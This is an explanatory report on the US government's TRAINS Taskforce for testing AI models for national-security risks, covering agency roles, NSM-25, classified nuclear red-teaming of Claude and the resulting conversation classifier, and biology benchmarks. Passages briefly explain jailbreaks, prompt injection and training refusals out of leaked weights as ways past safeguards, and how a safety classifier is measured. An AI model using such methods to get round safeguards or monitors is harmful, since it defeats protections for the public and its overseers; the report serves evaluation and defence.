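# The TRAINS Taskforce and US Government Testing of AI for National-Security Risks

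## What the taskforce is and why testing AI for security takes several agencies

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is a group of US government agencies that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangers to national security. A small unit ("the center") within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, chairs the taskforce. NIST's founding notice of 20 November 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supply, and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

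The center was the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

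### Who can judge a dangerous answer

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models of their time, such as the flagship systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They learn from enormous quantities of text, and their developers cannot list in advance everything they will be able to do. The taskforce exists because some of these abilities might help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Testers check for such abilities by giving a model questions and tasks and marking its answers.

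The hard part of testing AI for security risks is grading the answers. Suppose a tester asks a model about a difficulty in designing a nuclear device, and the model returns two fluent pages. An AI engineer can run the test a hundred times and calculate the margin of error, but it takes a weapons physicist to judge whether those pages would help a builder past the difficulty or mislead him. That physicist works for the Energy Department, knows the answer from classified work, and is not allowed to explain the grade to anyone without a security clearance.

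Secrecy covers the test questions and the model's answers as well as the results. A list of questions on weapons design would show which steps government experts think are hard, and a correct answer is as sensitive in a model's output as in a government file. Information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and about producing the material in them, has its own legal category, restricted data, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Tests that use restricted data have to run in a classified environment, meaning premises and computers approved for secret information, where only people with clearances may work.

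A frontier model normally runs on its developer's machines, and users reach it over the internet. Classified questions cannot be sent that way, so testing a model with them can mean placing a copy of its weights inside a government facility. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and the developer keeps them secret because anyone who had them could run the model. In National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden's October 2024 directive on AI, the White House (2024) told the Energy Department to set up the "technical and legal tooling" for moving models quickly and securely into such facilities.

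So in 2024, different organizations had the things a serious test needs. The center had people who knew how to test AI and working relations with developers. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies had the subject knowledge and the rooms cleared for classified work. The companies had the models, and they took part voluntarily. NIST set up the taskforce to bring these together.

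The line between the center and the other agencies is not sharp. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, the center asked for cyber experts, biosecurity experts and structural biologists as well as software engineers. Much of what one needs to know about hacking or biology is public, and a civilian office can hire people who know it, but it can do far less of this for nuclear weapons. The center's budget is also only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so it has good reason to borrow expertise even where it could in principle build its own.

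### Measuring what a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

Much of this testing is pre-deployment evaluation, done before a developer releases a model, while the developer can still delay or change it. Changing a model is harder after release, and practically impossible if the developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

An automated evaluation is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which a computer can rerun on every new model. In red-teaming, people look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or do harm. Red-teaming is slower and harder to repeat, but a person can follow up on a partial answer or try another approach. In NSM-25, the White House asked the Energy Department for automated tests, which the department would update regularly, and an interface for human-led red-teaming.

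A released model comes with safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) that keep it from giving dangerous help. Testers often want to work without them, because a refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that question but not whether the model knew the answer. Developers therefore frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

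Suppose testers put 100 questions on a dangerous subject to the version of a model that the public will get, and it answers 2 of them. They put the same questions to a version without safeguards, and it answers 70 correctly. The second result measures the model's capability, while the first measures how well its safeguards hold. But the first result overstates the safeguards' strength, because these testers asked plainly and a determined user would not. A proper test of safeguards involves attacking them with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads while doing something else.

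Capability and safeguards are separate measurements, and a policymaker who confuses them will overestimate or underestimate the risk. If the stripped-down model had answered only 5 questions out of 100, leaky filters would matter little for that subject, because the model would have little knowledge to reveal. At 70, security depends on the safeguards and on nobody stealing the weights, because a person who has the weights can train the refusals away. For an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the risk therefore depends almost entirely on capability.

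A model may score low on capability because the testers failed to get the best out of it, and a hostile user with more time may succeed. This is presumably why the White House, in NSM-25, wanted the Energy Department to test models both as they came and, where appropriate, after "fine-tuning or other modifications that could enhance performance" (fine-tuning is additional training on selected examples). A good result on safeguards soon becomes outdated, since people keep finding new jailbreaks and companies keep changing their filters.

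Official documents list measuring dangerous capabilities and testing whether protective measures work as separate tasks. In NSM-25, the White House told the center to write guidance on each as a separate item. In its 2025 notice, NIST listed evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological capability under one heading and the testing of jailbreaks and prompt injections under another.

Agencies also test AI they are thinking of buying, to see whether it is reliable enough for their own work. NSM-25 left that job to each agency, outside the center's responsibilities. A Pentagon trial of a chatbot for its analysts is therefore separate from the testing that concerns the taskforce, even if the chatbot is the same.

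### How the government divided the work

These were the taskforce's first members, with what each of them knows:

- **The center** (Commerce Department): how to test AI models, and whom to talk to at the companies.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA)**, the Defense Department's code-breaking and electronic-intelligence agency: offensive cyber operations, meaning how attackers get into networks and what they do there.
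- **The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office**: military uses of AI.
- **The Energy Department**, with ten of its national laboratories: weapons physics and radiological materials. The department includes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons.
- **The Department of Homeland Security**, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA): threat information on chemical and biological weapons, and the protection of critical infrastructure.
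- **The National Institutes of Health**: biology and medicine, pathogens included.

NIST named these members but did not assign them subjects. The roles of the NSA, Energy and Homeland Security come from NSM-25, while those of the Pentagon's AI office and the National Institutes of Health are inferred from their usual work.

NSM-25 is also the fullest public explanation of how the agencies should divide the testing. A developer willing to take part would deal with the center, the government's primary contact for AI companies on testing. The center would lead unclassified tests before release on cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", a model's capacity to act on its own. The White House gave nuclear risk to the Energy Department, the only subject it expressly withheld from the center. The NSA's AI Security Center would run classified tests of whether a model could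 speed up offensive cyber operations. NNSA would test for nuclear and radiological dangers, using restricted data where necessary, and the Energy Department had to finish its initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it at the right level of classification.

Any agency that tested a model then had 30 days to share its findings with the center, as far as classification rules allowed. If the center or another agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the center would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. A company would therefore hear from one office even though several had tested its model. The exception for classified information matters a lot because a developer can do more with an explanation of what went wrong than with a bare warning, and the explanation is the part most likely to be secret.

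The plan for chemical and biological weapons was less finished. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the center had to write a roadmap for classified tests. Homeland Security was to supply threat information and help interpret results, and Energy was to start a pilot project to provide the facilities. The roadmap also had to address how to keep the tests from looking like offensive weapons development, a problem that secrecy makes worse because outsiders cannot check.

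These were all instructions, which are weak evidence of what happened. The NSA and NNSA had 120 days to get ready, until February 2025, a month into the next administration. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is addressed to the secretaries of war, energy and homeland security, among others, but not to the commerce secretary.

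The 2024 division of labor is therefore no longer presidential policy, but the center kept much of its role. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced CAISI in 2025, Lutnick kept the center as industry's primary contact and as leader of unclassified evaluations, working with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The center's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, uses nearly the same wording.

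The NSA could take on more of the testing because it already has cleared staff and secure computers and could hire AI testers. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 moved partway in this direction by giving it its own testing route. Fewer handovers would probably make tests faster, but the NSA is no more qualified than the center to judge a pathogen or a warhead design, so it would still need the Energy Department and the biologists. Openness would likely suffer too. A civilian agency could share its findings with the public and other researchers, and analysts doubted that this would continue under security agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 report. Almost any reorganization would leave expertise split among agencies, though which one should chair the taskforce is much more open to argument.

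### The limits of the public record

Almost none of the taskforce's own results are public. In its founding notice, NIST said members would conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, but it named no tested models. In May 2026 NIST reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It said only that evaluators from across government may take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. It did not say how many of the 40 involved another agency, and a member could have contributed anything from a full classified test to a comment on a draft.

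Classified findings would stay out of public view in any case, but the unclassified work has also become harder to see. The Hindustan Times reported that in June 2026 administration officials told the center to halt publication of its model assessments, and in November the Associated Press described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

This report attributes an evaluation to the taskforce only if a document names the taskforce. It attributes tests that the center ran to the center, and tests that the NSA or NNSA ran alone to that agency. If nobody has disclosed who took part, the report leaves the attribution open, because belonging to the same taskforce is poor evidence that agencies ran a test together.

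Seven cases follow, from the founding in November 2024 to the White House's closer control of the center in the autumn of 2026.

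## The founding in November 2024

NIST announced the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024, just under four weeks after President Biden signed NSM-25 and two months before he left office. That day, officials from nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network links government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk, it had just completed its first joint test, on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. The test covered the model's general academic knowledge, its work in several languages and its tendency to make things up. Unlike the network, the taskforce had only American members, and it dealt with far more sensitive subjects.

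### What NIST announced

NIST's notice named five subjects for testing (listed in the previous section) and left room for others with the words "and more". The subjects overlap. A model that can break into a water company's control system is both a cybersecurity risk and an infrastructure risk. Testing for it would involve the NSA's knowledge of how attackers get in and CISA's knowledge of what happens when the pumps stop. Radiological security covers radioactive material that someone spreads without a nuclear explosion, for example with ordinary explosives. This takes far less skill than building a nuclear bomb, so a much less capable model could be dangerous. "Conventional military capabilities" is the vaguest item. It could mean help with designing missiles or planning an attack, but NIST gave no example.

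The Energy Department supplied the most members. The copy of NIST's notice on the department's website lists ten laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design nuclear weapons and their components. Most of the others are better known for research in energy, materials, computing or biology. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, whose directors both received NSM-25, were not on the initial list of members. NIST expected more agencies to join.

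NIST promised that the members would jointly develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess risks, and conduct red-teaming exercises. A benchmark is an automated evaluation that several testers share so they can compare models. A high score does not establish how dangerous a model is, so a risk assessment also considers who might want to use the model, what materials and skills they would still lack, and how much they could already find in a library. Much of that is threat intelligence, which several other members had but the center did not. NIST gave no dates for this work and did not promise to publish the results.

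### What the October memorandum ordered

NIST wrote that the taskforce "operationalizes" the approach to AI safety that Biden had directed in NSM-25, but the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) does not mention the taskforce. In it, Biden ordered a different interagency body, the AI National Security Coordination Group, to form within 45 days. The chief AI officers of the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to chair the group. It was to align agencies' rules for buying, approving and using AI on their own classified and military systems. The Commerce Department was not among its founding members.

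The taskforce could help carry out one part of NSM-25, the section on testing. The previous section of this report described who was to do what, and the table gives the deadlines as calendar dates, counted from Biden's signature on 24 October 2024.

| Subject | Lead agency | Task | Deadline | Classified tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and autonomy | AI Safety Institute | Test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 | No |
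| Misuse of models generally | AI Safety Institute | Tell developers how to measure dangerous capabilities and check safeguards | 22 April 2025 | No |
| Offensive cyber operations | NSA security center | Build the capacity for rapid, systematic tests | 21 February 2025 | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department, mainly NNSA | Build the capacity for rapid, systematic tests | 21 February 2025 | Yes, and unclassified ones |
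| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 | As needed |
| Chemical and biological threats | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for future tests | 22 May 2025 | Yes |
| Chemical and biological threats | Energy Department | Start a pilot project with expertise and facilities | 21 July 2025 | Yes |
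| Critical infrastructure | Homeland Security, through CISA | Keep applying the institute's guidance | Ongoing | None ordered |
| Conventional military capabilities | None | None | None | None ordered |

The last two rows show that NIST gave the taskforce a wider list of subjects than Biden had given the agencies. He assigned nobody to test for conventional military capabilities, and he assigned CISA to apply guidance rather than test models.

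NIST's notice did not name some of the subjects that Biden had told the institute to test. One was whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models that could, though the notice's "and more" may cover this. The institute's tests were also to assess risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). A group made up largely of security agencies was poorly suited to assessing those risks, and the institute could do so without them.

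Biden's order called for testing only two models and was "subject to private sector cooperation". Before a model came out, the institute was to give its findings and any suggested fixes to the developer, the president's national security adviser and, where appropriate, other agencies. The developer could then act on the results, but the institute would have no power to delay the release.

The classified work was further along in some subjects than in others. Biden told the NSA to "develop" its testing capacity within 120 days. The Energy Department only had to "seek to develop" its own in that time, presumably because it also had to build facilities that could run models alongside restricted data. For chemical and biological threats, he asked for a plan first and a pilot project two months later. This was probably because no single agency had both the knowledge and the facilities, as the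 NSA did for cyber operations and the Energy Department did for nuclear weapons.

Biden also required annual reports, the first due by 21 July 2025. The institute had to summarize the tests it had run or other agencies had shared with it, and say whether any fixes had worked. The Energy Department had to do the same for nuclear and radiological risk and recommend corrective action, including any steps needed to protect restricted data. Both had to judge whether their testing methods were good enough.

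These reports would be the closest thing to a record of the testing that the taskforce was meant to coordinate. But they were to go to the president through his national security adviser, and Biden did not require anyone to publish them. Biden's testing deadlines also all fell after Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025.

### What one laboratory said it would bring

A month after the announcement, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, one of the ten laboratories in the taskforce, published an account of joining (PNNL, 2024). It named two representatives. Jessica Baweja is an applied research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI.

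Neither Baweja nor Hodas is a weapons specialist, which is a little surprising because Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) grew out of Hanford, the site that made plutonium for the first American atomic bombs. PNNL described its experience mostly in terms of AI. It had helped build an AI literacy training program for a platform shared by several national laboratories, and it had groups promoting good practice with generative AI and the data behind it. Baweja said that the taskforce let "AI safety experts" evaluate models before deployment for risks they might pose to the public and ways people could use them for harm. Hodas thought that organizations often adopt a new technology before anyone has had time to understand its limits, and that testing could show which safeguards it needs.

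The laboratories have AI researchers as well as weapons experts, and some of those AI researchers were in the taskforce from the start. A psychologist can be useful too, because a model's instructions help an attacker only if he understands them, trusts them and notices the mistakes. Baweja and Hodas may also have been contacts who would bring in chemists or radiation experts when a test needed them.

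The article is weak evidence about the testing itself because it is a laboratory's publicity about work that had barely begun, and it names no model, subject or classified exercise.

### A taskforce without a charter

NIST created the taskforce through an announcement that cited no statute, charter, budget or power to compel anyone, and no charter has become public since. The agencies may have a private agreement, because they could hardly share classified results without rules on who may see them. Outsiders do not know who can admit or remove a member, whether the taskforce votes, or whether it must approve anything before the center acts.

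The taskforce appears to be informal. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* placed it within the AI Safety Institute, while NIST presented it as a partnership across the government. In the center's May 2026 announcement, NIST called it "CAISI-convened" and "a group of interagency experts". This wording suggests that the center organizes regular meetings of people who keep their jobs elsewhere. A legally separate interagency body would normally have a founding document that officials could cite.

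The taskforce had no legal basis through its chair either, because the center still had no statute of its own in June 2026. That month, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In the bill's text, the House Science Committee (2026) listed the center's activities as measuring AI risks, helping outside organizations and federal agencies exchange information, and supporting American leadership in AI, but the list did not include an interagency taskforce. The bill also provides for a "transfer study", which presumably means a study of moving the center to another part of the government.

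The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* has one section on the center and another on interagency coordination and testbeds, facilities for trying out AI systems. Either bill would make it harder for a future president to abolish the center, which chairs the taskforce. The taskforce would gain the same protection only if Congress also required the other agencies to take part.

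NIST also did not mention funding for the taskforce, although in the same week members of the international network announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to MeriTalk. NIST said that taskforce members would "lend" their expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, so each agency presumably pays for its own staff and computers. This arrangement is cheap and suits work that needs a weapons physicist for only two weeks. But it makes the taskforce depend on its members' budgets. If a laboratory runs short of money and recalls its experts, the taskforce has no funds of its own to replace them.

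The taskforce also cannot force a company to hand over a model, and the center has no authority over the other members. Even Biden's order to share test results with the center lapsed when Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. In a fact sheet, the White House called NSM-25 "an outdated document" that had burdened American AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

The taskforce's informal status has mixed consequences for how long it will last. NIST could set it up within weeks and add agencies without asking Congress. Trump did not abolish it when he rescinded Biden's NSM-25, because that memorandum had not created it. When Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, the taskforce continued with CAISI as its chair because there was no legal text to amend.

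The same informality would let the taskforce disappear unnoticed. Agencies could stop sending people to its meetings without announcing it, whereas Congress normally has to pass another law, in public, to end a body it has written into law.

### How people received it

Early coverage was mostly neutral. Government Technology's *Federal Task Force to Identify Implications of Evolving AI* largely restated NIST's notice. *US Government Team Formed to Serve as AI Watchdog* (Smith, 2024) called the taskforce a watchdog, which implied more than NIST had promised. A watchdog can normally inspect the organizations it watches or publicly accuse them, but the taskforce had no authority to inspect and no stated plan to make public accusations.

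NSM-25 attracted more comment than the taskforce did. The day after its release, Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024) called the institute's new role as industry's main contact a "coronation". The Future of Life Institute (2024), a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, called the memorandum progress but wanted the government to move from voluntary commitments to mandatory ones. It also urged officials to carry out the memorandum whoever won the election.

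After Trump's victory, Defense One reported doubt about the future of the institute, which chaired the taskforce. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had led to the institute's creation, and Trump had promised to repeal that order. MeriTalk reported that members of Congress were trying to write the institute into law before a repeal could endanger it. They did not succeed, and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The institute survived as a center without "safety" in its name. Reporters were right that it had little legal protection, but they underestimated how useful the new administration would find it.

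### A standards agency in the chair

NIST has no weapons or intelligence role and no power to regulate AI companies. In 2024 it was open to question whether one of its units should chair a group that includes the NSA and the nuclear laboratories, and officials still disagreed about it in 2026.

The Biden administration's case rested on the need to work with industry. In a fact sheet on NSM-25, preserved by the American Presidency Project, the White House said industry's main contact would have a staff of technical experts who understood a fast-changing technology. Testing before release depends on companies volunteering their most valuable property. A developer, particularly one with foreign customers, may find it easier to hand an unreleased model to a measurement office than to an agency whose job includes breaking into foreign networks. In June 2026, when the center's role was in doubt,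 companies including OpenAI spoke to administration officials about preserving its power, the Hindustan Times reported.

A standards agency also has less of a stake in the results. The NSA looks for ways into other countries' computers, so a model that is good at finding them is both a danger and a tool it might want. Its testers would not necessarily hide what they found, but they would have to choose between warning the developer and keeping quiet, a choice the center's staff would not face. NIST is also used to making measurements comparable. If every agency designed its own tests, the government might struggle to tell whether a model that worried the nuclear scientists was unusual or typical of its generation.

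The first argument against this setup is the center's low rank. It is a small office asking for help from agencies with far larger budgets, and it can offer them only access to models and contact with one another. Once the NSA or the Energy Department has its own arrangements with developers, it has less reason to come to the center's meetings.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because NSM-25 left the classified tests to other agencies and limited what they could tell the center about them. The center's staff can obtain clearances, but a chair that sees only part of the evidence will struggle to compare the risks, and its judgment may be weakest on the models that matter most.

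Some members of Congress want to give security agencies the central role directly. A House bill from July 2026 would have the NNSA run an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program", according to *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science bills. The bill would change less for nuclear risk than it seems to, since Biden had already given that subject to the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA.

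A bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, goes much further. They introduced it on 10 November 2026, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would review whether powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would have to give the NSA access before release. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, developers could go ahead with deployment.

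The bill shows how much the case for a civilian chair depends on testing being voluntary. Developers who can refuse testing need a tester they are comfortable with, and the center is a strong candidate. If the law required them to cooperate, their comfort would matter much less, and the NSA's clearances and computers would matter more. But the NSA would still need biologists from other agencies and someone to organize their help.

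## Testing for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons risks

The taskforce's civilian chair can do less by itself on nuclear weapons than on any other subject, because US law classifies almost everything a tester would need to write down.

### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act treats all information about nuclear weapons design as restricted data unless the government has decided to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", since a weapons physicist's notes on a new finding are secret before any official has seen them. Most government secrets, by contrast, become secret only when an official decides that releasing them would damage national security.

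Congress adopted the rule in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb and lawmakers wanted to keep it that way. If new results had become secret only after an official reviewed them, anyone could have published them before the review.

The act does not say that the information has to come from the government. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the government can treat a private person's deductions as secret. A language model learns from similar sources, and even one trained only on public text might combine facts into a correct statement about weapons design that the government considers restricted data.

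When an AI model is tested on nuclear weapons, the grader's remarks are as sensitive as the questions and answers. If she marks a paragraph as wrong, readers learn where to look, and if she corrects it, she has written down a secret. Scores can also reveal information. If a model correctly answers 19 out of 20 questions about one difficult step, anyone who sees the score knows the model is reliable on that step and can ask it for help if it is already public. For similar reasons, the Energy Department tells staff with clearances not to comment on whether published claims about weapons are accurate.

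A developer's engineers need security clearances to install or repair a copy of its model in a classified environment. That copy is not updated as the public version changes. It may also lack the public version's filters and monitoring, which often run as separate programs on the developer's servers. Classified tests are therefore better suited to measuring what information a model can provide than how well its safeguards work.

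Graders need a clearance that covers restricted data and a reason to see the particular information. A clearance from another agency is not always enough. Most people who qualify and also understand weapons design work at the weapons laboratories, where they have other jobs. Outside scientists cannot repeat the test or dispute a grade, so the laboratories would have to check one another, as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have long done with weapon designs.

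A developer that gets only a warning without details from NNSA could block all conversations about nuclear physics, but then it would turn away students, reactor engineers and doctors who work with radioactive materials. To avoid this, it needs a description of dangerous conversations that is precise enough to use and general enough for NNSA to release.

### NNSA's work with Anthropic

The best-documented attempt to write such a description came from NNSA's work with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The work began in April 2024, six months before Biden signed NSM-25. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made it public on 14 November, six days before NIST announced the taskforce. NNSA staff were red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. The model ran in a top secret environment,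 which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic had prepared it for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

The pilot was due to run through February 2025 and to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024, about five months before the pilot was reported. Claude 3 Sonnet was also commercially available before NNSA began testing it, so this testing, though serious, was not pre-deployment evaluation.

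Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations that wanted to run their own tests. The public still does not know whether NNSA's experts found that Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, or whether any help it gave went beyond what a determined person could look up.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that, after a year of red-teaming, NNSA had given it a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with Anthropic's staff. The company used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign while they are going on.

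NNSA could probably release the indicators because a classifier does not need information on whether weapons advice would work to pick out a person who seems to be trying to learn how to make a weapon. But a legitimate nuclear researcher and a would-be bomb-maker may ask similar things, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out, so they are not always easy to tell apart.

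Real conversations would have been the best material for testing the classifier, but Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy and NNSA had to protect its classified information. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

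### How good the classifier is

In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

The overall figure is the least useful because it depends on the mix of prompts. The classifier's only mistakes were weapons queries that it missed. It missed 5.2 percent of them, which came to 3.8 percent of all prompts, so weapons queries must have made up about 73 percent of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). In real use they would be a tiny fraction of conversations.

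The perfect record on harmless prompts is also limited evidence, because if the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45). At 95 percent confidence, zero errors on 80 prompts rules out only error rates above roughly 3.7 percent.

This matters because real attempts are rare. If 20 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects came from people who wanted to build a weapon, the classifier would catch about 19. With a 1 percent error rate on the rest, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, and a person or another system would have to separate the 19 from the harmless ones.

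Anthropic did not say whether it calculated the published figures on new prompts. If it reused prompts it had already used to adjust the classifier, the figures overstate the classifier's performance.

By the time it published its article, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, and it reported some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together, which gives more context than a single conversation. The article's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate discussions was therefore too strong.

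Anthropic said the classifier had flagged prompts from its own red-teamers, who did not know it was running, and offered this as evidence that the classifier catches real threats. This is encouraging, but the red-teamers were deliberately writing concerning prompts, and a real bomb-maker would have reason to sound innocent. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, has a background in nuclear safety. She dismissed Anthropic's promise as a magic trick and security theater. In her view, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

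She is probably right about blueprints, since nobody has shown that Anthropic trained Claude on classified files. Her argument is weaker when the help does not depend on secrets. Much information about nuclear weapons is public but scattered and hard to follow, and a model might explain it and connect the pieces, as Morland did. NNSA's graders are the people who could judge whether Claude does this well enough to matter, but they cannot publish their grades. The decision to build a classifier is only weak evidence that they found something, because a classifier is an easy precaution and Anthropic justified it by pointing out that models are becoming more capable.

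### Whether the taskforce had a part in it

No public document connects this work to the taskforce. Anthropic thanked NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, without naming the laboratories, and did not mention the taskforce or the center. The department and ten of its laboratories did join the taskforce, but seven months after the red-teaming began. Biden's memorandum directed agencies to share their findings with the center. The department may have done so for Claude, but nobody has said that it did. Anthropic offered the method to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

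On this evidence, the project belonged to NNSA, the laboratories and one company, Anthropic. It also depended on Anthropic's relations with the government, which broke down in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic would not drop its rules against using it for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that on 27 February the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

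A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Trump had given agencies six months to phase it out. The spokesperson did not say whether testing a model for dangerous knowledge counted as using it. Anthropic could keep running the classifier on its own computers, but without NNSA it would struggle to update the indicators or check new models against classified knowledge. The nuclear experts risked losing access to a leading model because of an unrelated dispute. Working through the taskforce would not have preserved their access, since the order applied to every agency.

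### Chemical and biological weapons

Nobody has published a comparable account for chemical or biological weapons, so the following description of the taskforce members' roles is largely an inference from their areas of expertise.

US law has no equivalent of restricted data for biology or chemistry. Officials can classify particular findings, such as intelligence about a foreign weapons program, but most research in these fields is open because medicine, farming and industry depend on it.

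Scientists at the National Institutes of Health could do much of the grading in the open. They know which laboratory procedures look simple on paper but fail in practice, so they could judge whether a model's plausible answer would work. Homeland Security has information that is more likely to be secret, such as who has tried to make these weapons and what stopped them. If most past attempts failed because people could not obtain an ingredient, a model that explains chemistry well adds less risk than its test scores suggest. The Energy Department's national laboratories have their own chemists and biologists, and secure computers for tests that combine open science with secret intelligence.

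The center has published results from some biology tests. On 19 November 2024, the day before NIST announced the taskforce, the institute and its British counterpart released a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included questions on research biology.

Most of the other public tests come from companies and independent researchers. The cheapest use multiple-choice questions. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed material they considered too sensitive to release, so the benchmark measures knowledge closely related to the dangerous material. A model that does badly on it is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, but doing well may take no more knowledge than a good graduate student has.

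The Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere released in 2025, comes closer to practical work. Its 322 questions cover problems that arise during experiments, which people usually learn to solve from colleagues in the laboratory. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions within their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored about 44 percent. The test compares only written answers, however, and a virologist who gets a question wrong may still solve the problem in the laboratory by trying again.

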